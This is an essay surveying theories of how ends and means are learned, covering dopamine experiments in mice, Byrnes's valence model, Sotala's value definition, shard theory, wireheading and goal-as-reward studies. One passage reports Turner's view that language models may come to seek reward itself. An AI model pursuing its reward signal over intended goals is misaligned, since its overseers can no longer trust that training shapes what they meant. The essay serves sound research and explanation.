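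Qian and colleagues trained mice to associate an odour with water, then gave one group extra water without warning between trials. Those mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but a new odour announced it. These mice licked as much as before in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much less. ANCCR, which looks back from rewards to the cues before them, had difficulty explaining this difference because the original odour had come before the same share of rewards in both groups. A temporal-difference model could explain it if the model counted the gap between trials as a state. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting.

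A commentary in the same issue, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), argued that these results reaffirm the prediction-error account. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, by a scientist who also favors that account, added an experiment from the writer's own laboratory. Researchers suddenly moved mice in a virtual-reality corridor closer to a reward or further from it. Dopamine briefly rose or fell with each move, as expected if it tracks moment-to-moment changes in value. The writer argued that ANCCR does not reproduce this pattern, although Jeong's team had said that it did.

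*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the other side. It compared mice that had one minute between trials with mice that had ten. The first group needed 94 pairings of cue and reward on average to show learning, and the second needed about 9, so both took roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the cue also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second group. Standard temporal-difference learning can reproduce these results if the second group is given a learning rate ten times higher, but it doesn't explain why the rates should differ. In ANCCR, this difference in learning rate follows from the way learning happens at each reward.

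In a 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues returned to the question of what remains when a reward stops. Mice first learned that either of two tones might bring sugar water. One group then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped responding to it. A second group had the same experience, except that the other tone still sometimes brought sugar. Later, when both tones brought sugar again, the first group resumed licking in response to the first tone within a few trials. The second group relearned it as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

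In the team's interpretation, hearing the tone without sugar had taught the first group not to expect any, but had not changed their memory that sugar comes after that tone. Only getting sugar without the tone could erase that memory. When the team suppressed dopamine during those rewards, the memory remained.

The dispute was still open late in 2026. The temporal-difference account better explains jumps in value and the effect of announcing extra rewards, while ANCCR better explains the effect of spacing and the erasure of memories. Neither side holds that the brain reserves dopamine for ends, since on both accounts a signal for food comes to produce a response much like the one to food itself. They disagree about what the brain keeps when the reward stops. A temporal-difference value is only a number, and it fades. If Jeong's group is right, the brain also keeps the link between a means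 and its end after the animal has given up on the means, so the link is still there if the end becomes available again.

### Byrnes on thoughts, concepts and credit

The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has made the fullest argument that this kind of learning mixes ends and means. In *Valence & Normativity*, he describes one part of the brain as producing thoughts and another as giving each thought a valence, a single measure of how good or bad it seems. If someone in bed thinks "I'm going to get up" and the thought has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, another thought, most likely about staying in bed, replaces the first.

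In this account, thoughts consist of concepts a person has learned, so nobody can want something they have never conceived of, though they may find it rewarding when they come across it. Since valence belongs to thoughts, the same action can be attractive or unattractive depending on how the person thinks of it. Someone may want to go to the gym when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but not when they think of it as an hour in a loud, cold room.

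Byrnes thinks the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. For example, how a person feels about the thought of a teddy bear on a bed depends on how they feel about that bear, teddy bears in general and fuzzy things. He acknowledges exceptions, such as when someone enjoys the thought of a hated enemy's defeat.

A concept can gain valence in two ways. Innate drives, which are genetically built circuits that respond to things like pain or eating when hungry, can sometimes mark the current thought as good or bad. The rest of the time, the brain uses a learned guess based on the valence of similar past thoughts. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates the innate circuits from the more than 90% of the brain that, in his view, starts with no knowledge and learns everything from experience.

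Byrnes compares this guessing to temporal-difference learning, but adds that the sequence it learns from can take place entirely in a person's head. If one thought often leads to another, the valence of the first moves towards that of the second. Someone who keeps switching between thoughts of the resolution and the cold room may find the room a little less off-putting and the resolution a little less inspiring. An end can therefore make a means more appealing, but a disagreeable means can also make an end less appealing, much as Dewey thought.

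Credit assignment is the process that determines which concepts gain or lose valence when something good or bad happens. Byrnes's rough rule is that whatever the person is thinking at the time gets the credit. He uses this to explain odd mistakes like one the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes, in which she felt butterflies on a date and concluded that this was love when she was coming down with flu.

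Credit assignment also depends on timing. If someone is punched in the back while thinking about last night's television, their attention has to shift to the pain before the brain assigns credit, or they would come to dread the programme. Once the brain can predict a reward well, no prediction error is left to assign, so the first concept that predicts the reward tends to keep the credit.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes illustrates how desires are learned by imagining a person with a small demon in her head. She makes plans to get what she desires, while the demon sees only how strongly she desires each thing and how much reward then arrives. If she desired something by 10 points and the reward turned out to be −5, the demon lowers her desire for whatever she is thinking about at that moment. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so over the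 years it leaves her with a mix of desires that aren't entirely consistent.

This process does not label anything as an end or a means. Byrnes likes wearing a watch because it has helped him tell the time, and he likes feeling good for its own sake. As far as he can tell, the brain's computation is the same in both cases. A thought comes up, it has high valence, and he is inclined to act on it. He finds some support in how people hesitate when asked in a survey whether beauty that nobody will ever see matters to them for its own sake, as if they had no stored answer.

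### The phone and the Twitter feed

Byrnes thinks a person can take a step towards a goal without coming to want the step itself. When he first owned a smartphone, he sometimes took it out to check Twitter, though he had no desire to take out the phone for its own sake. He acted on the thought of taking out the phone and then checking Twitter, which appealed to him only because it included checking Twitter.

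After many repetitions, credit assignment had given the first half a valence of its own, and he began reaching into his pocket without knowing why. Byrnes says he had now acquired an "instrumental preference", whereas before he had only done something instrumental. Byrnes regards this change as habit formation.

Instrumental values ordinarily depend on a belief about what they will lead to. Byrnes's early reaching depended on a belief that it would lead to Twitter, but his later reaching did not. The later preference is instrumental in origin, because it grew out of wanting to see Twitter, but Byrnes is no longer aiming at Twitter when he reaches.

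Critics might also deny that the later reaching expresses a preference. Arpaly and Schroeder would probably call it a mere habit, like that of the man who turns on every radio he sees. Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that leads a person to do one thing instead of another, including the pull of a cigarette or of a song stuck in the head. He treats it as almost true by definition that the brain picks the more desirable option. By this definition, every habit involves a desire. Under a narrower one, he could still claim only that repetition changed what moved his hand.

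Byrnes adds that an artificial system need not mix its preferences in this way. Its designers might have it record how it came to value each concept, with one dotted line running from an innate drive to "Twitter" and another from "Twitter" to "take out the phone". He presumes that these lines would not affect what the system did, but people could read them to find out why it had a given preference. He offers this as a rough idea and does not know whether it would work. Such a record would show where a preference came from, but not whether the system would keep reaching for the phone if Twitter closed down.

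The claim that the brain uses the same computation for means and ends rests mostly on introspection and a general theory of how the brain works. Byrnes has no experiment that compares the two directly. His example suggests that the brain stores more about a thought than its valence. At first, the brain held a plan in which the phone led to Twitter, and a person who can make that plan can usually say which part is the goal. Even when two thoughts have equal valence, the rest of the brain can treat them differently. For instance, a person might look for a substitute when the means becomes impossible but give up when the end does.

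Byrnes's model has one sharp line, between innate drives and learned thoughts. He insists that innate drives are not goals. Goals such as getting out of debt and reducing suffering consist of concepts that people learn during their lives, so people's ends fall on the learned side together with their means.

### Sotala's definition of human values

Kaj Sotala reached a similar position while looking for a definition of values that designers of AI systems could use. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines human values as "mental representations that encode the brain's value function". They encode it through affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept and varies with context.

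Sotala wanted to replace the economist's notion of a preference, which is based only on what someone chooses. In one experiment, young children pointed at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five, so by the economist's notion they preferred fewer treats, which is surely wrong.

In Sotala's account, the brain groups situations that have led to reward into a concept, and the concept takes on the feeling of reward. An early game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind did something comparable when it learned Space Invaders. It represented positions of similar value as close together, even when they looked quite different on the screen.

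Phobias show how such feelings can spread. Someone who fears snakes may start to refuse trips to the zoo. Later they may feel anxious anywhere a friend might suggest the zoo, such as a party, and then in situations that tend to lead to parties. The fear moves back from the snake as value moved back from the juice to the tone. This resemblance suggests a similar learning process, but people can also reason that a party might lead to an invitation to the zoo.

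Affect also changes with the state of the body, as an estimate of future reward should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they begin to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state and discovered that they now like it. The simplest kind of temporal-difference learning has trouble explaining this, because the rats would have to taste the water again before it could correct its estimate. If affect encodes a value function, that function must be more flexible than the table of values for the tone and the light.

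Under Sotala's definition, rewarded concepts are "valued for their own sake", which would make every value an end. Yet a diagram in the same paper shows reward producing two kinds of value. Intrinsic values survive when cut off from the original source of reward, while instrumental values lose their appeal. Sotala therefore still distinguishes ends from means by whether they depend on that source, but gives both the same origin. The paper does not explain why a particular concept becomes one kind or the other.

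Sotala acknowledges other gaps in the theory. People can want things without liking them, as in some compulsions, and wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain. Sotala focused on liking, on the hunch that it is closer to what people truly value. The brain may also have several learning systems, and the theory was not yet precise enough to yield new predictions.

### Origin, storage and dependence

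These accounts are most successful at explaining where values come from. Mill could say only that people come to love money by associating it with what it buys. Temporal-difference learning specifies how much value a cue should gain on each occasion, and what it gains that value from. The experiments with artificial bursts of dopamine show that something like this can happen in an animal.

Learned reward predictions also make a want's origin less useful for telling ends from means. Byrnes holds that all valence ultimately traces back to innate drives. A child's liking for sweets may come straight from such a drive, but most adult wants have drawn value from dozens of other concepts. A father's love for his daughter and his interest in his bank balance would both have long histories of that kind.

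The evidence on storage supports a narrower conclusion than Byrnes's. Dopamine neurons respond to rewards and to signals that predict them, so the brain does seem to have a common way of registering that something matters. But this does not show that the brain forgets what each thing is good for. The animals in Seitz's experiment learned about a particular reward, and even after Jeong's mice had stopped expecting sugar, they apparently remembered which tone it had followed. A brain could rate ends and means on one scale and still keep a separate record of what leads to what, which would distinguish means from ends.

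The accounts differ on how a value depends on what it leads to. A planner stops wanting a means as soon as it learns that the means no longer serves any purpose, but keeps wanting an end even when nothing further comes of it. The value of the tone fits neither description, because it depends on the juice but starts to fall only on the trial after the juice stops, and then fades gradually.

In Byrnes's model, some learned values might last much longer. When no innate drive intervenes, the brain treats its own guess about a thought's valence as correct, which Byrnes calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. A person who likes the idea of having money would then feel good when thinking of it, and that feeling would confirm the guess. The liking could still fade if thoughts of money regularly led to duller ones. Whether it lasts would depend on what else the person thinks about and on which innate drives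 money engages, such as a drive to be admired. The learning rule alone cannot explain why love of money would survive a currency collapse in one person but not in another.

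## Shard theory: values as learned influences that depend on context

In Byrnes's model, years of learning leave a person with thoughts that feel better or worse. The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began from a similar picture of the brain in 2022. Their essay *The shard theory of human values* argues that a reward strengthens whatever led up to it, mainly for use in similar circumstances. If so, people end up with many separate influences on their decisions, rather than a list of ends or even one fixed rating for each thing they care about. Pope and Turner call these influences shards, and different circumstances bring out different ones.

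The theory grew out of work on AI. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described it as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning have in common. Pope and Turner wanted to understand childhood before anyone tried to build something similar, because it is the only known learning process that reliably produces minds that care about one another.

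### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, starts out locally random. Genes determine roughly where signals from the eyes and ears arrive, but not the fine connections within each region. A newborn therefore has no ready-made circuit for recognising a pouch of juice or for wanting one.

Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. The brain constantly guesses what it will sense or think next and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. This needs no teacher, because what the brain actually senses or thinks next is the right answer. Over months of guessing, a baby builds a model of the world, learning that juice pouches exist, that a pouch still exists after it slides behind a cushion, and that turning the head changes the view.

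Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, with innate circuits that produce reward in response to simple events, such as sugar reaching a hungry baby's tongue.

The argument depends less on the assumption that the cortex starts out random than on the other two assumptions. One of the essay's authors told a reader that the account of how reward shapes values would work without it. But if it turned out to be false, he said, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and he would trust the account less.

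Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, covering both a nurse's concern for the family's comfort and the pull of an open biscuit tin. A shard is a set of such influences that developed from similar rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, uses friendship as its example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so those thoughts come more easily in similar situations.

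### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner explain how a shard grows by following a baby who likes juice. They offer the details as informed speculation.

At first the baby waves its arms with little purpose. One day its hand closes on a juice pouch, some juice reaches its tongue, and the sugar circuit produces reward. The brain strengthens a crude link between seeing a pouch straight ahead and grabbing. The baby now tends to grab any pouch in front of it, but this is hardly a goal yet, because the baby does nothing when the pouch is behind it.

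Other links form in the same way. Suppose a baby glimpses a pouch behind it, happens to turn around soon after, and gets juice. It then becomes more likely to turn around in that situation. The baby now has several small rules, one for a pouch in front, one for a pouch behind, and perhaps one for an adult holding a pouch. Pope and Turner call each rule a subshard, and together the rules make up the juice shard.

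Meanwhile the baby has been learning what its movements lead to, so a rule can now respond to a prediction instead of to something the baby sees. The baby crawls round the sofa when it predicts that this will probably bring a pouch into view. This is a simple form of planning, and the brain strengthens it for the same reason it strengthened the grab.

By this stage the baby has other shards too, including one for the company of friendly adults. A baby that kept turning between the juice and an adult would reach neither, so learning favours brains that settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan only in the sense that its activity makes the brain more likely to carry the plan out.

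Suppose the juice shard adds three points to any plan that ends in juice when a pouch is in sight, but only one point when it isn't. The company shard adds two points to any plan that ends with an adult. The baby will crawl to the juice when it can see some and to the adult when it can't. No fixed number of points for juice would predict both choices, so the baby does not fit Yudkowsky's four-part decision maker, which gives each outcome one fixed utility. An economist could keep the utility function by counting visible juice and hidden juice as different outcomes. But the list of outcomes would then grow with every new circumstance, and readers could learn less and less from it about what the baby wants in general.

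### Why the baby wants juice and not reward

Every time the baby drinks juice, it also gets a reward from the sugar, so it isn't obvious why it should come to want the juice and not the reward. Pope and Turner answer that credit assignment can strengthen only what took part in the baby's decisions. Those decisions involved seeing, reaching for and turning towards a pouch of juice. They didn't involve the thought that juice would activate a circuit in the baby's brain, because babies don't have such thoughts. The reward therefore strengthens juice-seeking without becoming the thing the baby seeks.

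Turner developed this point in a companion essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thought the word "reward" misleadingly suggested something a learner must want, and proposed "cognition-updater" as a more accurate name.

The argument is meant to explain why most people would refuse wireheading, alignment researchers' term for having electrodes permanently stimulate the brain's reward circuits. An adult considering the offer can predict quite well that it would bring plenty of reward but less juice, fewer evenings with friends and no more work on a half-built boat. The adult's shards grew around juice, friends and boats, so they weigh against accepting. Someone who wanted those things only as a means to reward should accept the offer.

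Rats seem to behave differently. In the 1950s, researchers put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. Some pressed it until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. Shard theory can explain this too, because the rats had already felt the current, and each burst had made them more likely to press again. It therefore predicts that people will refuse the electrode before trying it but may find it hard to give up afterwards. If that is right, a person's refusal is evidence of which rewards have shaped them so far, but not of how they would choose after trying it.

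The juice shard is derived by origin, because it exists only through sugar reward. This differs somewhat from Mill's account of money, in which one want grows out of another, because the baby didn't want the sugar circuit. The want for juice is still an end by dependence, since it doesn't depend on a belief that reward will follow, which the baby could lose.

Some wants fade without continued reward. If illness made sweet things tasteless, the child would probably keep asking for juice for a while and then lose interest. A woman who has always loved jazz may put on a record while she is depressed, find that it does nothing for her and not try again. But it doesn't follow that people want these things for the sake of reward. A friendship may also fade without regular meetings, yet people don't want friends for the sake of having meetings. The dependence test concerns what a person expects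 a thing to lead to. If it also counted whatever sustains a want in the brain, hardly anything would pass, not even a father's love for his daughter.

Shard theory explains means and ends by the same mechanism. A child who begs for coins only to buy juice from a vending machine may, after many trips, begin to collect them for their own sake, much as Byrnes began to reach for his phone without thinking of Twitter. The theory allows for every stage of this change, so it doesn't specify a moment when the coin becomes an end.

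### Whether reward itself becomes an end

Adults often choose a restaurant or a holiday by asking how much they would enjoy it, and Turner accepts that credit assignment could strengthen this way of thinking too. In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. If the person thinks about how rewarding the pizza will be, and it is, they become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. But they are also thinking about the shop, their wallet and their friends, and the brain strengthens those thoughts too. Turner concludes that reward could become one of the things a person wants, but is unlikely to become the main one.

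Turner noted in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for shard theory because a shard formed around pizza should favour the pizza. Turner takes it to mean that people usually care about their own experience to some extent. He also doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. Unlike in the pizza case, parents would probably choose their child's actual wellbeing over fake smiles.

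Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Turner's claim that reward does not "magically" create thoughts about reward and then strengthen them. Ngo replied that an intelligent learner would come to understand reward without any magic, by learning facts about itself. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically". He explained that he had meant reward does not automatically do both, since a learner could think about reward often without coming to value it as an end.

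Ngo then argued that Turner's claim needed an account of how terminal values differ from instrumental ones, and that in humans the distinction is "not that clear-cut". If everyone agrees that an intelligent learner will strongly want reward as a means, that is some reason to expect it to want reward as an end too, unless very different processes produce the two kinds of want.

This objection is especially strong against shard theory, which holds that the same process produces both. If a child can come to want coins for themselves because coins were part of so many successful plans, an adult can come to want pleasure for itself in the same way. The theory doesn't rule this out, and a defender can say only that pleasure would have to compete with everything else the person had already learned to want.

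Turner's best reason for thinking that reward-seeking would lose to other values is that people grow attached to their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and by then those attachments can resist change. He later decided that this argument does not apply to AI language models, because they are trained on text about reward before they are trained with reward, and he now considers reward-seeking in them more likely than he did in 2022. The argument still seems sound for people if reward means a signal in the brain. It is less convincing if reward means pleasure, because even a two-year-old knows that sweets taste nice.

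Byrnes reaches a similar position by distinguishing a weak drive to seek reward from a strong one. A person with the weak drive wants more reward if everything else stays the same, while a person with the strong drive would do anything to get it. For people, he roughly equates seeking reward with wanting to feel good. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive, because it requires only a concept of feeling good and some occasion on which credit assignment marks that concept as good. He thinks almost nobody has the strong drive, because it doesn't develop if the brain attaches value to something else even once.

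That last step shows that feeling good will not be the only thing a person wants, but not that the other wants will prevail when they conflict with it. For example, someone might care a little about their friends and still choose the electrode.

Turner later added a note saying that his essay concerned model-free methods, which learn from reward without planning. Seth Herd, answering the question *When is reward ever the optimization target* on a discussion site, pointed out that people plan, especially for important decisions, so the essay's claim does not apply to them. A person who knows that a drug would produce enormous reward could plan to take it.

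People's actions depend on how they judge their plans. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure it would give him intense feelings, the idea of taking it has little appeal for him. He judges the idea by the valence it already has. Reading about the drug hardly changes that valence, but taking it changes it a great deal, which is why people become addicted only after trying it. A person can therefore plan carefully without aiming at reward. Byrnes describes such a person as a maximizer of their present values, together with a process that occasionally revises those values to match reward more closely.

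If the revision were ever complete, the person would simply want reward, but Turner thinks a human life never gets that far. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually collect as much reward as possible, but the proofs assume that the learner tries every action often enough, which would soon kill a person. One reader replied that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs. That is true, but people who seek out drugs have usually tried some already, and most people never come near the complete exploration the proofs require.

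### Children, sweets and sunflowers

Pope and Turner tested their theory mainly by checking whether it explained known human behavior. One of their cases comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would wade into a pond and ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, but far fewer would give the price of those clothes to save a child in another country. If both choices served a single end, keeping children alive, distance should matter only where it changed the cost or the chance of success.

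According to shard theory, people learn the urge to help through experiences with others who are physically present. For example, a child helps a crying friend, the friend cheers up, and a parent approves. A drowning child in plain view therefore activates the urge much more strongly than a statistic about distant children does. On this view, there need not be any further fact about how much the person values a child's life in general.

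Other explanations also fit. People may doubt that a charity will spend their money properly, or expect more blame for walking past a pond than for ignoring an appeal. Evolution may also have made nearby suffering more moving than distant suffering. Shard theory would gain more support from a result that these explanations don't predict. For instance, it predicts that distance should matter less to people who have spent years helping strangers abroad and seeing the results, even when they have the same beliefs about charities as everyone else.

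Another example is a shopper who skips the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. A decision maker with fixed utilities for sweets and health would have no reason to do this, since it could walk down the aisle and still buy whatever it had already judged best. Shard theory predicts the detour because seeing sweets activates the sweets shard. Concern for health has more influence when the shopper enters the shop, and it can lead the shopper to choose a route that doesn't activate that shard.

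Another explanation, from economics, is that people give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. If the sweets were just as close but hidden behind an opaque screen, shard theory would predict less temptation, whereas a preference for immediate pleasure would not by itself predict any difference.

A theory can easily explain familiar behaviour if its proponents are free to invent a suitable childhood for anyone. To try to show that shard theory could not explain everything, Pope and Turner made up a false claim, that people become timid when tall sunflowers surround them. It is hard to think of a common history of rewards that would produce this reaction, so the theory implies that the claim is probably false.

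Shard theory rules out very little. When a reader asked for a prediction that could prove it wrong, one of its authors replied that the best way to refute it was to attack its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. Under the theory, values depend so closely on each person's past that the right history could produce almost any arrangement of them. A fair test would therefore have to control the learner's history, which is easier with animals.

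### Sunk costs in pigeons

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, a pattern called the sunk cost effect. In a 1990 experiment, volunteers imagined working for a company that was developing a new aircraft and had just learned that a competitor would probably reach the market first. Most chose to keep spending, and the more the company had already spent, the more willing they were to continue. A shard theorist can attribute the effect to a learned tendency to finish things. Finishing usually brings rewards, so the tendency becomes strong enough to operate even when giving up would be better.

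Pope and Turner acknowledged that pigeons also show the effect and that this counts against their theory, presumably because pigeons aren't taught perseverance as people are by parents and teachers. If both species make the same mistake, it may come from something their brains share.

The pigeon experiments are less damaging than they first appear. In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) trained four birds to peck a lit key for grain. The number of pecks required varied from trial to trial, and the birds could not know it in advance. In one condition it was 10 on half the trials, 40 on a quarter, and 80 or 160 on the rest. The birds could abandon a trial and start a new one by pecking another key.

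A pigeon that never gave up would need 45 pecks on average for each portion of grain. One that gave up whenever 10 pecks brought no grain would need only 21, because every new trial offered an even chance of success within 10 pecks. All four pigeons persisted too long in at least one of the conditions where giving up was better, mostly when persisting required few extra pecks.

The birds' history strongly affected whether they gave up. All four had persisted in this same condition before the study began. After training in which giving up was much better than persisting, they gave up consistently, even when they returned to the original condition. Adults working for clips of their favourite television programmes likewise made fewer sunk cost errors if giving up had clearly been the better choice earlier.

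*Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016) describes an attempt to train pigeons to commit the error. The pigeons learned that pecking a colour associated with the more laborious option gave them six seconds of access to food. They then came to prefer that option, though a version of the training with only three seconds of food had not increased their preference for it.

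These results suggest that experience can both produce and remove persistence in pigeons, as shard theory would predict. They count against the narrower idea that the error comes from a human upbringing. They are also compatible with an explanation that doesn't involve values. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggested that animals persist by default when giving up offers little advantage or when it is hard to tell when to stop. In support of this, their pigeons persisted less when a signal marked when the requirement had gone up.

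Researchers have tested shard theory more directly on artificial networks. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese in a maze. During training the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how near each was. The team found parts of the network that tracked the cheese and could redirect the mouse by altering them. The result illustrated competing, context-dependent goals, but in a very simple system. The work led to methods for steering language models by adjusting their internal activity. Turner has since become less committed to predicting which shards a training process will produce.

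### What the theory leaves out

Pope and Turner admit that they have not worked out an account of learned reinforcers, imitation or moral reflection. Learned reinforcers matter most for the question of ends and means, because a theory of how means become ends has to explain when something like praise or money comes to act as a reward itself. In the story about the baby, all reward comes from innate circuits. But if praise or money can become a reward, it can build new shards, and a person could come to value things very different from sugar and warmth.

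Udell's overview of the research programme, *Shard Theory* (2022), pointed to another gap in the theory. People get better at learning from their mistakes with age. Someone may realise at forty that a decision they made at twenty was selfish, and change as a result, even though nothing good or bad has just happened to them. The innate circuits that produce reward do not represent selfishness and should not improve with age. Udell suggested that shards might influence their own training by controlling what a person thinks about, but accepted that failing to explain human behaviour could be a reason to reject the theory.

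The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that reward explains human desires as fully as shard theory requires. The way people fear death or hope for their children's success did not seem to him to be learned from innate rewards alone. He found it more plausible that reinforcement learning is one of several processes that shape what people want.

In *Shard Theory*, Bose (2024) compares the theory with research on learning, attention and emotion. The theory fits conditioning well, such as when Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. But people also remember facts, copy one another and direct their attention on purpose. Someone reaching for a carton of juice in an office fridge may stop at the thought that it belongs to a colleague. Bose calls this a top-down influence, because a conscious thought overrides a conditioned response, and argues that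 shard theory does not properly account for it.

Pope and Turner could answer that concern for the colleague is another shard, which weighs against taking the juice. Their theory includes planning, and the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle is using a long-term aim to control a short-term urge. Bose replies to a similar example that nobody would need to diet if such aims always prevailed, but the theory predicts only that they will prevail more often at the shop door than in front of the sweets.

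The objection is stronger when applied to where the concern came from. As Bose points out, most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others tell them or from watching others. A child can learn from a story that stealing is wrong without ever having stolen anything or suffered for it. Other critics, who accept much of shard theory, also think that people acquire most of their abstract values through language and that innate drives only anchor them. To fit such cases into the theory, its proponents would have to say which reward strengthened the idea. The parent's approval is an obvious candidate, but it does not explain why some children keep the idea after they stop caring what their parents think.

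Bose also notes that conditioning can work on people who have no concept of the thing they respond to. A child might then reach for a juice pouch without wanting juice in any richer sense, like the man who turns on every radio he passes. This casts doubt on the claim that the juice shard is an end by dependence, because a bare reaction is not aimed at anything. The claim is stronger once the child can plan, since a child who looks behind the sofa, finds no juice and tries the fridge is clearly trying to get juice.

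On another point, evidence that Bose describes seems to support the theory. Lawrence Chan, who summarised shard theory in nine claims, wrote that a juice shard might work by bringing memories of juice to mind at useful moments. Bose doubts that the reward system can control what people are conscious of. Yet in an experiment that Bose cites, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later captured their attention immediately, and more so in people whose brains released more dopamine. The experiment tested attention rather than memory, but it shows that past reward can affect what people notice without their choosing to.

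Moral reflection may be the hardest gap to fill. A man who loves steak might read an argument about animal suffering, find no fault in it and stop eating meat, though he misses it every day. Shard theory can explain this if he already cared about suffering and the argument led him to see his dinner as a case of it. His new rule would then be a means, or part of a broader end he already had. But some people keep such a rule after forgetting the argument, or even after coming to doubt it. Their daily experience mostly counts against the rule, so something other than the pleasure of the food must sustain it. It might be pride, the company of other vegetarians, or simply having adopted the rule as a goal.

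## The view that adopted goals act as rewards

People take up goals that have never been rewarded before, although shard theory explains wants by past rewards. For example, a man who decides to swim across a lake may be delighted when he manages a mile in the pool, though he has never crossed a lake and nobody is paying him to. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that adopting a goal is enough to make reaching it work as a reward, even if it was never paired with food, money or praise. If so, people can make something an end by deciding to pursue it.

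### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield (2019) begin *Where does value come from?* with what they call the reward paradox. A programmer who trains a system to play a video game can use the score as a reward, but an animal receives no score from its environment. It receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Their worth also changes. For example, a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian.

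Their solution extends an old theory of hunger and thirst, in which animals act to bring their bodies back to a desired state, or setpoint. Reward is then the progress an action makes:

reward = distance from the setpoints before the action − distance afterwards

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. On a graph with one axis for each need, it is 5 units in a straight line from its setpoint. A unit of food would leave it 3 short of both and cut the distance to about 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. A unit of water would leave it 2 short of water and 4 short of food and cut the distance to about 4.47, so the reward is 0.53. The animal should therefore eat first. If it lacked nothing, the same food would take it past its setpoint and the reward would be negative.

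Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form further setpoints as they learn, for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. In their example, a school student choosing a career can't compare every possible future by the total reward it would bring, so she settles on becoming a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that. Passing an exam now rewards her because she has that goal. This reverses the order in temporal-difference learning and shard theory, where wants grow from reward.

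Money fits this account awkwardly because people who get richer often keep wanting more. Juechems and Summerfield point to New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. They also accept that some pleasures, such as an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach, have nothing to do with setpoints, so their account covers only part of what people want.

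Juechems and colleagues looked for signs of setpoints in the brain. Volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked how much each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of how many animals the zoo held. The brain therefore seems to track progress towards a balance that nobody is born wanting. But the volunteers wanted the balance because it earned them money, so the result shows only that the brain can track progress towards something wanted as a means.

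### Goals as feedback

In most experiments on choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option also best fits their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from goal fit by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option instead. Choices and brain activity followed the goal more closely than they followed reward, but the team also found separate signals of expected reward, so the adopted goal had not replaced the older values.

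A goal could guide choices in this way without causing any learning. The stronger claim is that reaching a goal drives learning, as food and points do. McDougle and colleagues tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022) by using unfamiliar abstract images as feedback while people learned by trial and error. The images substituted for rewards and produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Because the images were new, they could not have gained this power by repeated pairing with something good. The team also found evidence that prefrontal regions involved in deliberate control might help assign the value.

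Goals may affect learning even when people are earning ordinary points. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream, their favourite of the two flavours usually on sale, and then notices that the cart also has pistachio, which they like more. The chocolate is just as good as before, but it disappoints them because their goal was to get the best ice cream available.

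In an experiment with 800 people that Molinaro and Collins reanalysed, one symbol paid 10 points a quarter of the time and was the worse of its pair. Another paid a single point three quarters of the time and was the better of its pair. When the two symbols later appeared together, people chose the first only 42% of the time, though it paid an average of 2.5 points and the other only 0.75. Molinaro and Collins could reproduce this choice with a learner whose reward mixed the points with a yes-or-no signal for having picked the best option on offer:

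reward = ω × (1 if the goal was reached, 0 if not) + (1 − ω) × points

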